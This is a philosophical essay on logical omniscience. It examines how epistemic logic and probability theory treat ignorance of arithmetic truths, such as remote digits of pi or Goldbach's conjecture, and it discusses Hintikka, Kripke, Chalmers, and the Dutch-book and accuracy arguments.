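# Logical omniscience and necessary falsehoods for agents with bounded computation

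## Why standard models of belief leave no room for arithmetical ignorance

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. No person or machine has it, but the agents in the two standard formal models of belief do. Epistemic logic represents an agent's knowledge by the situations that the agent cannot rule out. Probability theory, used as a theory of rational belief, gives the agent a credence in each statement, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The agent in the probabilistic model has credence 0 in "2 + 2 = 5" and in every other statement that arithmetic refutes, however long the refutation is.

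The problem of logical omniscience is how to describe a bounded agent, meaning a person or machine with limited time, memory and computing steps that reasons well without knowing all of mathematics. Each of the assumptions that together produce omniscience seems harmless on its own, which is a large part of why the problem has been hard to solve.

### Three sentences of arithmetic

It is hard to be ignorant of whether 2 + 2 = 5. A child may get the sum wrong, but anyone who understands the symbols can refute the equation in seconds.

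The $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is fixed, and known methods would produce it if someone could run them for long enough, but nobody can. Most people, if pressed for their credence that it is a 7, would say one in ten.

Mathematicians have neither a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, nor a counterexample to it. Nobody knows whether more computing would help. A search through the even numbers will eventually find a counterexample if the conjecture is false, but if it is true the search will run forever, and only a general proof could settle the question, if one exists.

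The refutation of "2 + 2 = 5" is worth writing out, because the harder cases use the same kind of step. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. Its language has a name for 0 and a symbol $S$ for "the next number after", so that 2 is short for $SS0$ and 5 for $SSSSS0$. Two axioms govern addition:

$$x + 0 = x \qquad\qquad x + Sy = S(x + y)$$

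Apply the right-hand axiom twice and the left-hand one once:

$$SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0$$

Suppose that 2 + 2 = 5. Then $SSSS0 = SSSSS0$. By another axiom, numbers with the same successor are equal, and applying this axiom four times removes four $S$'s from each side, leaving $0 = S0$. This contradicts the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number. The derivation uses the axioms eight times in all.

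If the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is not a 7, PA refutes the sentence "The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7" in the same way. Computing a digit reduces to a series of additions, multiplications and comparisons of whole numbers. Each step is as easy as the ones above, but there are too many to work through.

### What is computable and what is feasible

A theorem of PA is a sentence with a finite proof from PA's axioms. A sentence is decidable in PA if either it or its negation is a theorem, and undecidable if neither is. An answer is computable if some program always halts and outputs it. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input.

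Both "2 + 2 = 5" and the sentence about pi are decidable in PA. Goldbach's conjecture may not be. (Oddly enough, if it is undecidable then it is true, since any counterexample would yield a refutation in PA.)

Knowing that a question is decidable is little help to a bounded agent if deciding it takes too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the gaps between feasible and infeasible computations are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind. One of his examples, from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956, is the problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A program can always decide this by checking all $2^n$ strings of symbols (coded as 0s and 1s). With $n = 1000$, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long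 before the program finishes. Faster methods might exist, but nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that no polynomial-time method solves the problem in general.

Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for feasibility. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps is much faster in practice than one taking $n^{10000}$, although only the slower one counts as polynomial. Still, the distinction matches the familiar difference in difficulty between multiplying and factoring. Products and prime factors follow equally surely from the numbers given, but schoolchildren multiply two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known method for factoring an $n$-digit number into primes takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$.

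### Knowledge as truth in every open world

The standard account of "the agent knows that" goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The truths of logic and arithmetic hold in all of these worlds, which makes them necessary truths. Necessity in this sense, as Saul Kripke stressed, concerns how things could have been, not how anyone finds out. The agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information.

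The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the account with Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can hear it. There may be a hen in the yard, and there may be a dog, which makes four worlds. The hen always clucks; the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so the two worlds without a hen drop out, and the two that remain differ only over the dog. The hen is there in both, so she knows about the hen. The dog is there in just one, so she does not know whether there is a dog. In symbols, with $K_a\varphi$ for "agent $a$ knows that $\varphi$" and $wR_aw'$ for "at $w$, agent $a$ cannot rule out $w'$":

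$$w \vDash K_a\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w' \vDash \varphi \text{ for every } w' \text{ such that } wR_aw'$$

This works well for hens and dogs, but not for the sentence about pi. For Zoe to be ignorant of the digit, she needs an open world in which it is a 7 and another in which it is something else. One of these is not a possible world, so the model excludes it, and Zoe counts as knowing the digit. She also counts as knowing every consequence of what she knows. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, gives the argument in terms of sets. If the agent knows $\varphi$, every open world is in the set of worlds where $\varphi$ is true. If $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, that set is contained in the set of worlds where $\psi$ is true. So $\psi$ is true in every open world, and the agent knows $\psi$.

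One can reach the same result without mentioning worlds. Two rules suffice:

- Valid sentences are known: if $A$ is a theorem of the logic, then so is $KA$.
- Knowledge distributes over implication: $K(A \to B) \to (KA \to KB)$.

Suppose that the agent knows $A$, and that $A \to B$ is a theorem. She then knows $A \to B$ by the rule about valid sentences. Since she also knows $A$, she knows $B$ by distribution. The derivation does not depend on how long it took anyone to prove $A \to B$.

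The simplest epistemic logics treat each basic statement as an unanalysed letter. If "2 + 2 = 5" is just the letter $p$, no rule of logic excludes a world in which $p$ is true, so its falsehood has to come from axioms about numbers. Suppose, then, that the language can express arithmetic and the agent knows the axioms of PA. A proof of a theorem $T$ is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, $A_1$ to $A_n$. The sentence $(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \to T$ is then a truth of pure logic, which the agent knows by the rule about valid sentences. Since she also knows the axioms, she knows $T$ by distribution. She therefore knows that 2 + 2 is not 5, and she also knows the $10^{100}$th digit of pi.

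Goldbach's conjecture shows how the two routes can differ. If PA proves or refutes it, the agent knows the answer by derivation from her axioms. If PA does neither, the conjecture is true and therefore holds in every possible world. The possible-worlds model then implies that she knows it, although she could not prove it from her axioms even with unlimited deduction.

Hintikka saw the difficulty himself. Already in 1962 he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a person who knows that $p$ "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly if the two are complicated. In a paper of 1975 he put the trouble as a clash between four claims, which Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out roughly as follows:

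1. An agent knows a statement if and only if it is true in every world that is open to her.
2. Some agents know a statement without knowing everything that it logically implies.
3. A sentence is logically true if and only if it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that is open to an agent is logically possible.

One of these claims must be given up. Jago uses Fermat's Last Theorem to defend the claim that agents sometimes miss consequences, since it is hard to maintain that mathematicians learned nothing when they got the proof. The example counters the view that deduction yields no new information because the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises. Hintikka agreed that agents do miss consequences and gave up the claim that open worlds are always possible. Rasmussen sorts many later proposals by whether they alter the definition's notion of knowledge,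 of truth or of a world.

Standard models can also be read as describing implicit knowledge, in which case logical omniscience is not a defect. The computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished explicit knowledge, which an agent can act on and use to answer questions, from implicit knowledge, which by definition includes everything that follows from it. Implicit knowledge is the right thing to model for some purposes, such as describing the information stored in a database. But someone betting on a digit of pi needs explicit knowledge.

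### The same result for credences

The argument for probability is shorter still. Suppose that $A$ implies $B$. Then $B$ can be true in two ways that exclude each other, with $A$ or without it. Credences in exclusive cases add up, so

$$\Pr(B) = \Pr(A) + \Pr(B \text{ and not } A)$$

and since no credence is negative, $\Pr(A) \leq \Pr(B)$. An agent can never be surer of a statement than of its consequences.

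*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so an agent whose credences are coherent (obey the laws of probability) must be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Her credence in it is therefore 1. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives its negation a credence of 1 and the claim a credence of 0. A credence of one in ten, which nearly everybody would give, is incoherent either way. The paper notes that the problem was recognized at least as early as 1950, by the statistician I. J. Good.

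Here, one statement "implies" another only if the conditional linking them could not have been false. If it is raining in Oslo, then "if 1 + 1 = 2, it is raining in Oslo" is true, but it could have been false, so nobody should be certain of the rain because of it. The conditional about pi could not have been false. This is why probability theory handles ordinary ignorance well but arithmetical ignorance badly. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because an unseen coin toss fixed the input, or because the program computes whether some far-off digit of pi is even and we have not done the calculation. We can work out the digit just by thinking, but we have to look to learn how the coin landed. Uncertainty about what follows from things we already know, which thinking can remove, is called logical uncertainty.

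Probability theory also assumes logical omniscience in its account of learning from evidence, so one cannot set the assumption aside and keep the rest of the theory. The entry on logical uncertainty on the online forum LessWrong explains that to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences, one must judge how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, and so must know what the hypothesis implies.

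In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, posed a puzzle about this, which the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes in his reply. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would entail paradox. Hacking regards the difficulty as entirely general and pi as only a vivid example.

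Coherence does not require the bettor to compute anything, since a lucky guess would do. Someone who puts credence 1 on the right digit for no reason is coherent about it, while someone who spreads her credence evenly over the ten digits and bets accordingly is incoherent. A standard that rates a lucky guess above a sensible spread of credence may describe something of interest, but it gives no guidance to a person who cannot do the computation.

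### Not omniscient, and not a fool

A model can avoid logical omniscience by representing an agent's knowledge as an arbitrary list of sentences, which need not include what those sentences entail. Such an agent can be ignorant of a digit of pi. But she can also fail to make even simple inferences, so that she knows that it is snowing and that it is cold whenever it snows, yet does not know whether it is cold.

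An answer to the problem must therefore meet two conditions, which Rasmussen states as non-closure and non-ignorance. Under non-closure, a bounded agent's knowledge does not automatically contain everything that repeated use of a non-trivial logical rule would yield. This holds even for the rule "from $A$ and $B$, infer $A$ and $B$ together", because enough repetitions produce a conjunction too long for anybody to take in. Under non-ignorance, an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference, and knows the rule, can draw the conclusion given enough resources. For credences, the corresponding demand is that an agent should give "2 + 2 = 5" a credence of 0 or very near it, but may give each possible value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi a credence of one in ten.

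Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use two games to argue that an account of belief must measure the work of drawing consequences. Many adults know how never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows how never to lose at chess. In game theory, the two games are much alike and differ mainly in the size of the search, so an account on which agents simply see or miss such consequences cannot distinguish them.

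The rules used to derive omniscience also explain the tension between requiring a bounded agent to reject "2 + 2 = 5" and allowing her not to know a digit of pi. One of these rules, distribution, amounts to the ability to make a single elementary inference, from "if $A$ then $B$" and $A$ to $B$. An agent without this ability would be irrational. But a long proof consists only of elementary inferences. If the agent can make each inference in the refutation of "2 + 2 = 5", and makes it every time it comes up, she will also know the digit of pi.

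## Necessary falsehoods that thought can refute and those that need evidence

People can also be ignorant of necessary truths outside mathematics. For most of history nobody knew that water is H₂O, although on the view that Saul Kripke made standard, it could not have been anything else. No possible world contains water that is not H₂O, so the possible-worlds model rules out this ignorance in the same way that it rules out ignorance of a digit of pi. Philosophers have a good repair for the case of water, but it doesn't work for arithmetic because it relies on the fact that nobody can work out the chemistry of water just by thinking.

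### Could it have been otherwise, and could thought settle it?

Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, separates two distinctions that philosophers had tended to treat as one. A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, and contingent if it could. A truth is a priori if someone could know it by thinking alone, and a posteriori if knowing it takes evidence from experience. One might expect the two distinctions to coincide because a thinker could supposedly go through all the possible worlds in her head and see that a statement holds in every one. Kripke remarks that this is "not so obviously feasible at all".

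Goldbach's conjecture is one of Kripke's examples. If it is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A direct calculation would confirm this, and its result could not have been different. If the conjecture is true, calculation would show that each of 4, 6, 8 and so on is a sum of two primes, and there are no other even numbers that might have been exceptions. The conjecture is therefore either necessarily true or necessarily false, but it does not follow that anybody knows which, or even that anybody could. An infinite mind could check every even number, but he leaves open whether a finite mind could ever settle the question.

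Chemists had to do experiments to find out what water is made of. Once they knew, they could also say that a liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same.

| Statement | Could it have been true? | What would settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | No | A few steps of thought |
| Water is not H₂O | No | Chemistry, and no amount of thought without it |
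| Goldbach's conjecture | Only if it is in fact true | If it is false, a long enough search; if it is true, a proof, should one exist |

Nobody knows Goldbach's conjecture to be true, and the lack of a proof does not mean that settling it requires an experiment. *Kripke*, a University of Washington course handout, therefore misclassifies the conjecture by listing it, along with the example of water, as a necessary a posteriori truth.

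### A scenario for water, but none for 2 + 2 = 5

The repair for the water example comes from two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning with two ways to evaluate a sentence at a possible world. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (Chalmers 2011) uses it to model what people may fail to know. Its basic notion is a scenario, a maximally specific way things might be, as opposed to a way things might have been.

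Take a world where a clear, drinkable liquid fills the rivers and comes out of the taps, but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. If it turns out that our own world is like that, is water H₂O? No, because "water" is our word for the stuff in the rivers, and that stuff has turned out to be XYZ. Now hold fixed that the stuff in our rivers is H₂O, and ask what would have been the case if the rivers had contained XYZ. In that case they would have contained something other than water. Chalmers says that the XYZ world verifies "water is not H₂O" but does not satisfy it. With $D_w$ for a complete description of the world $w$, the two relations are roughly these:

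$$w \text{ verifies } s \quad\text{if and only if}\quad D_w \to s \text{ is a priori}$$

$$w \text{ satisfies } s \quad\text{if and only if}\quad D_w \to s \text{ is necessary}$$

The description $D_w$ has to avoid words like "water". Every possible world satisfies "water is H₂O", so if the description could include that sentence, every world would also verify it, and the difference would disappear. $D_w$ therefore describes the liquid in the rivers in neutral terms and leaves the reader to work out whether it is water.

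Hintikka's definition of knowledge can now use verification in place of satisfaction. If Zoe has never studied chemistry, some of the scenarios open to her verify "water is not H₂O", so she does not know that water is H₂O. A chemist's evidence rules those scenarios out. The model can represent this difference without impossible worlds because it changes how sentences are evaluated at possible ones.

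For a scenario to verify "2 + 2 = 5", its description $D$ would have to make the conditional "if $D$, then 2 + 2 = 5" a priori. But the refutation of "2 + 2 = 5" uses no information about rivers or anything else in the world, so thought alone can refute the equation whatever $D$ contains. A description that led a priori to "2 + 2 = 5" would lead a priori to a contradiction, and would not describe a way things might be. The same goes for every wrong value of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, since the length of the calculation makes no difference to the argument. One can of course imagine people who use the numeral "5" for the number four. They would say something true with the sentence "2 + 2 = 5", but it would not be what we mean by it, and Chalmers evaluates the thought that a speaker actually expresses. (Robert Stalnaker holds that arithmetical ignorance really is ignorance about words.)

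Chalmers accepts the consequence, offering this set of scenarios as a model of reasoners who may lack evidence but can do any amount of a priori reasoning. Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, likewise holds that the scenarios can model someone who does not know that water is H₂O, but not someone who does not know Fermat's Last Theorem. Jago, in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, objects that such a model has trouble accounting for the information people seem to gain from logical inference, because it contains no scenarios for a proof to rule out.

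Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true but that no possible being could know this a priori. Then no a priori reasoning could rule out that the conjecture is false, even though it is true in every possible world. Chalmers calls such a truth a strong necessity. He mentions the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, as a candidate, but he thinks that there are no strong necessities. The truth about the digit of pi can't be one, because a finite calculation would settle it.

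### Knowable by whom?

The definition of "a priori" contains the word "could", so which truths count as a priori depends on how broadly one reads that word. Kripke asks whether it means possible for God, for the Martians or "just for people with minds like ours". He suggests avoiding the phrase "a priori truth" where possible and asking instead whether a particular person knows a particular thing on a priori grounds.

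Philosophers who keep the phrase usually read it generously. *Direct reference and the Goldbach puzzle* (Rinner, 2023) defines the a priori as what ideal reasoning, free of cognitive limitations, could establish. For Chalmers, a thought is a priori if some possible mental life could start with it and come to accept it with a justification that doesn't depend on experience. He notes in a footnote that if no mental life could contain more than $10^{100}$ steps, statements with longer proofs would no longer count as a priori. He doubts that possible minds have any such limit, but if they do, he would rather stop defining the a priori in terms of possibility than accept this result.

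"Knowable a priori" therefore describes a statement, regardless of who is thinking about it. Whether someone knows the statement at a given time depends on what she has worked out or heard by then. Whether she could come to know it within a budget also depends on the size of that budget, which might be an hour with pencil and paper or a thousand lines of proof. An ordinary adult knows that 2 + 2 is not 5 and could work it out again in a moment. The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is just as knowable a priori, but nobody knows it, and nobody will ever have a large enough budget to work it out.

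Chalmers suggests several narrower notions that one might use instead, such as what is obvious or what someone can prove in $n$ steps of logic. Using them would change the list of scenarios, and he expects it would also require restricting or dropping the rule that any scenario that verifies $s$ and verifies $t$ must verify "$s$ and $t$", along with similar rules for the other logical connectives. If those rules stayed in place, scenarios would probably verify all the logical consequences of whatever they verify, and most of the omniscience would return.

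### Treating a computation as an observation

People can learn from experience what they could have worked out by thinking. In Kripke's example, we learn from a computing machine that some number is prime, though nobody has proved this or done the calculation by hand. We believe it because of what we know about the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so our evidence is a posteriori. Someone who did the calculation could still know the same thing a priori.

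This suggests a quick way out of the whole problem. Perhaps somebody who is unsure of a digit of pi is only unsure what a good computer would print, and probability theory has no difficulty with uncertainty about what computers print. Suppose that a woman gives each possible value of the billionth digit a credence of one in ten. She believes that a certain program errs once in a thousand runs, and that when it errs each of the nine wrong digits is equally likely. The program prints a 7. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence that the digit is a 7 should be

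$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.999}{0.1 \times 0.999 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.001}{9}} = 0.999$$

She is now exactly as sure of the digit as she is of the program, which seems right.

The calculation would be the same if a mathematician with the same error rate had told her the digit. People get most of their beliefs about advanced mathematics this way. Bjerring says he has excellent empirical reasons to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, but he would refuse a bet that won him a penny if it were true and lost him his laptop if it were false. Someone can even learn that a proposition is true without knowing its content. In Rinner's example, a reliable source has told Harry that "Sally" is true, but Harry knows only that Sally is a proposition his friends believe. Sally is in fact the proposition that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Someone who accepts a theorem on trust, knowing only its name, is in roughly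 the same position as Harry.

Mathematicians sometimes depend on a computer. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand, which they checked with a computer. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians therefore know the theorem partly by experiment, since they rely on evidence that the computer worked properly. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make the knowledge empirical, any more than relying on one's memory does in a long proof by hand. Even if Tymoczko is right, the theorem could not have been false, and thought without limits could still establish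 it, so unlike "water is H₂O", it does not fail in any scenario.

The weak point of the proposal is the one in ten that the woman started with. Bayes' theorem takes her from 0.1 to 0.999, but the laws of probability do not allow her the 0.1. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Let $W$ be the statement that the machine runs a correct program for the digit without a fault, and $E$ the statement that it prints a 7. No possible world contains a machine that computes the digit correctly and prints something else, so $W$ implies $E$, and for a coherent agent

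$$\Pr(E) \geq \Pr(W)$$

A logically omniscient agent who is certain that the machine works is certain, before anyone switches it on, that it will print a 7. If it prints a 4, she learns that it is faulty, but she can learn nothing about pi from the machine.

So the observation account works for someone who already has sensible credences about arithmetic and wants to know how far to trust a calculator. It does not explain how she can trust the program without knowing what it will print, which was the original problem. It is also little help with the $10^{100}$th digit, which no machine will ever print.

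One could extend the account to a person's own thinking, and treat doing a sum in her head as observing her brain. Asvin G. describes mathematical research similarly in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*. In Shannon's information theory, a deterministic computation cannot yield more information about the data than the data already contain. But a mathematician who checks a special case may move from 50% to 95% confidence in a conjecture, and Asvin G. counts this as a large gain in information because her uncertainty was about the conjecture, not the data. This seems a fair description of how mathematicians work, but it takes the 50% for granted, just as the example of the billionth digit took the one in ten for granted. Asvin G. says that exactly how mathematicians update such confidences is an open question.

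### Does 2 + 2 = 5 deserve a credence of exactly 0?

If knowledge of sums depends on brains, which make mistakes, then even the easiest sums seem a little less certain. In *Infinite Certainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that nobody should be completely certain that 2 + 2 = 4. He doubts the evidence that convinced him, which he could have hallucinated or could be misremembering, but he accepts that the equation is always and exactly true, if it is true at all.

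Yudkowsky measures confidence by calibration. Someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks that "2 + 2 = 4" might just reach this level, but that "53 is a prime number" would not. At 99.9999%, the claim covers a million statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He says a trillion statements would take a hundred human lifetimes, but at the same rate they would take about 950,000 years. He also quotes Rafal Smigrodski as saying that a credence of 1, once given, can never be undone.

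The calibration test is less decisive than it looks because it measures a speaker's record over a class of statements, and the result depends on the class. Someone who has to come up with 10,000 different claims will eventually get one wrong, but she can check 2 + 2 on her fingers as often as she likes.

A more fundamental reply is that this is doubt about oneself rather than about arithmetic. Yudkowsky is hallucinating in some possible worlds, but 2 + 2 = 5 is false in all of them, so a coherent agent can give some credence to the claim that she is hallucinating but must give none to the equation.

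In practice, however, the two doubts are hard to keep apart. Kripke notes that a person who has read a proof in a book, and rightly believes it, may still suspect that she has made a mistake. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes an example from the philosopher David Christensen that makes this suspicion harder to dismiss. Even if I have never made a mistake in balancing my checkbook, I am not entitled to be certain that I never could, and if I could, it is hard to see how I can be certain that I have not just made one. A person has access to arithmetic only through her own reasoning, so if she doubts her reasoning, she should also hesitate to bet her house on the sum. The omniscient agent could not hesitate, even if she learned that someone had given her a drug that makes people bad at sums.

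For a bounded agent, then, a minute credence in "2 + 2 = 5" can be a sensible allowance for her own mistakes, at the price of a minute incoherence. Little depends on the choice between that and 0. (In logical induction, the method that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, credence in a refutable statement falls towards 0 over time and need not start there.)

Some philosophers have proposed a principle called regularity, which says that no coherent hypothesis may get a probability of 0. The laws of probability already give 0 to incoherent hypotheses, so the two requirements together reserve 0 for incoherent hypotheses only. David Lewis defended regularity as a condition on reasonable initial credences. He argued that a person who starts with a credence of 0 in a hypothesis, and learns by Bayes' theorem, will never come to believe it on any evidence. This is close to Smigrodski's worry, but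 it doesn't support Yudkowsky about arithmetic, because Lewis makes an exception for the proposition that is true at no worlds, and "2 + 2 = 5" is true at no worlds. Nine of the ten possible claims about the $10^{100}$th digit of pi are also true at no worlds, but a person would have to know the digit to give 0 to the right nine.

Greco himself objects that regularity requires more credences than anyone but a logically omniscient agent could manage. It requires a positive credence for every coherent hypothesis, including the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat, and there are a great many of these. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so most experts don't expect anyone to find a polynomial-time method for it. Greco thinks that people instead follow Savage's recommendation and consider only a "small world" that leaves out most possibilities. A poker player, for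 example, considers only the 52 standard cards and in effect gives a credence of 0 to her opponent's holding an "earl of quills". This doesn't make her closed-minded, provided that she would replace her model if such a card appeared on the table.

Applied to arithmetic, Greco's small-worlds approach greatly weakens the complaint that a credence of 0 or 1 is irrevocable. A shopkeeper can add up prices with a credence of 0 in "2 + 2 = 5" and still reconsider if she starts getting a different answer from her till, her colleagues and counting on her fingers. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi could use a small model that treats all ten digits as equally likely and leaves out the arithmetic connecting them to the definition of pi. But it would be foolish for a shopkeeper to leave out the arithmetic for "2 + 2" in the same way, and Greco grants that nobody yet has an adequate account of how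 people should choose their small worlds.

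## The view that omniscience is the right ideal

Although people are not logically omniscient, many philosophers hold that a perfectly rational agent would be, and that the standard models are correct when read as descriptions of this ideal. On their view, someone who has a credence of one in ten in a false claim about a digit of pi is not fully rational, even though nobody could blame them for it.

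### What an agent could not defensibly deny

Hintikka defended his logic along these lines in 1962. As Jago explains, Hintikka meant that it would be indefensible to claim knowledge of the axioms of PA while denying knowledge of a theorem, not that someone who knows the axioms has worked out every theorem. If the agent would accept some argument from the axioms to the theorem, she would be irrational to keep saying that she does not know whether the theorem is true.

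This works well for "2 + 2 = 5". Someone who claims to know the axioms but is unsure about the sum can read the eight-step refutation, and then she has no excuse for being unsure. But nobody can show her the calculation that would settle the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, so by Hintikka's own definition she can defensibly say that she knows the axioms and does not know the digit, although his logic rules this out. Jago raises the same problem about sentences too long for any physical being to take in. The definition also fails in the other direction. Almost anyone would agree, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a theorem of Hintikka's logic.

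One could amend the definition so that denying a theorem is indefensible whenever a proof exists, even if nobody could follow it. The defence then becomes circular, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm first noted. Hintikka wanted defensibility to explain why someone who knows the axioms should count as knowing what follows from them, but the amended definition only restates that it follows.

Someone who asserts the axioms of PA still takes on a more modest commitment: if a proof of a theorem turns up, she must accept the theorem or give up an axiom. This applies to the digit of pi as much as to 2 + 2. Levesque's notion of implicit knowledge is similar. It doesn't help a bettor price a bet on the digit, because her implicit credence in the correct digit is 1 but she can't tell which digit that is.

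### Omniscience as a requirement of reason

Declan Smithies (2015) makes the bolder claim that rationality itself requires logical omniscience. As Pettigrew (2020) reports the argument in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and the truth of a logical truth gives us reason to believe it. So we should believe every logical truth.

The view depends mainly on the claim that a logical truth supplies its own reason for belief. A person who is unsure of a theorem does not lack any evidence, so it is natural to say that she already has all the reason she could need and has failed to respond to it. By contrast, the fact that a coin landed heads gives someone who has not looked no reason to believe that it did.

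Idealists can also answer the complaint that coherence ranks a lucky guess above a sensible spread of credence by distinguishing having the right credence from reasoning well. A detective may have decisive evidence against the butler but suspect him only because of his moustache. His belief is supported by the evidence but not based on it. Similarly, someone who guesses the right digit of pi has the right credence but has not reasoned well. This answer seems fair, but it means that coherence is only part of rationality and doesn't distinguish good mathematicians from lucky ones.

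The philosopher David Christensen, whose checkbook example challenges certainty about easy sums, also defends coherence as an ideal for degrees of belief in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). He grants that people can't attain it, but holds that we can use an unattainable ideal to appraise beliefs. This view has some merit, since we call a deluded man's beliefs irrational even if he can't help having them.

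Pettigrew's example of a first-year logic student pulls the other way. She has just learned to use truth tables, and her teacher asks her whether the formula known as Peirce's Law is always true:

$$((p \to q) \to p) \to p$$

The student's truth table has four rows. She does not seem irrational if she is less than certain when she starts, or if she grows more confident as each row comes out true. An idealist can agree that she is doing everything anyone could ask and still say that a thinker who saw the answer at once would be more rational. Pettigrew himself accepts that omniscience is a requirement for ideal agents with no limits on computing, processing or storage, but he denies that it is therefore a requirement for the student.

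The ideal removes limits on computing power but keeps limits on evidence, and the reason for treating them differently is not obvious. An agent with unlimited evidence would know how every coin landed, but nobody thinks rationality requires this of us. Idealists must say that computing power is different because rationality is about making the best use of one's evidence, which includes drawing its consequences. Their opponents can reply that the best use of evidence depends on the resources one has, including time.

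### The Dutch-book argument

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. Bruno de Finetti, one of its inventors, identified degrees of belief with betting prices. He called them incoherent if they leave a bettor open to a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts. The argument is that credences that break the laws of probability make bets look acceptable that together guarantee a loss, so credences ought to obey those laws.

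Suppose that a woman has a credence of 0.1 in "the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7", and that the digit is not a 7. She values a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true at 10 cents, and buys it at that price. The ticket pays in no possible world, so she loses 10 cents in all of them. A Dutch book usually needs several bets, but here one is enough. If her credence were 0.2, she would lose 20 cents, and only a credence of 0 would protect her. If instead the digit is a 7, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from her for 10 cents and collect $1, so she loses 90 cents in every possible world.

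De Finetti proved a general result. For each possible world, write down a list of the truth values of all the statements in question, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A set of credences is safe from Dutch books if and only if it is a weighted average of these lists. "2 + 2 = 5" has a 0 in every list, and an average of zeros is 0. The same holds for every statement that arithmetic refutes, because the length of the refutation doesn't enter into the theorem. (Hacking's version of the argument adds lists for worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out, and some of these have a 1.)

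The theorem covers two different kinds of loss. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.2 in each of the ten possible values of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. A bookmaker who knows nothing about pi can sell him a $1 ticket on every digit for $2 in total, and only one ticket will win. The man could discover this loss by adding up his own prices. A woman with a credence of 0.1 in each digit would pay $1 for all ten tickets and get $1 back. To be sure of a profit from her, the bookmaker would have to know the right digit or at least one wrong one. Nobody knows this, so nobody can knowingly offer her bets that guarantee a loss.

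Defenders of the argument reply that the sure loss is meant to reveal a flaw in the woman's valuations, not to predict that she will go bankrupt. She pays for something that could not have been worth anything. But so does someone in 1700 who buys a ticket on "water is not H₂O", and that person has done nothing irrational. Pettigrew makes the same point about a person who doesn't know that two names belong to one man. Losing in every possible world is therefore not enough to show irrationality. An idealist has to add that the loss could have been discovered by thought alone in the case of pi, but not in the case of water. That is true, but it matters only if failing to do an impossibly long calculation is irrational, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

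### The accuracy argument

The philosopher James Joyce (1998) offered an argument that doesn't mention bets. It assumes that credences are better the closer they are to the truth. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between each credence and the truth value (1 or 0), squares it, and adds up the results, so that a lower score is better:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i (\text{credence}_i - \text{truth value}_i)^2$$

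A credence of 0.1 in a necessary falsehood has a squared error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$ in every possible world, while a credence of 0 has no error in any of them. The credence of 0.1 is therefore accuracy-dominated, meaning that some alternative is more accurate in every possible world.

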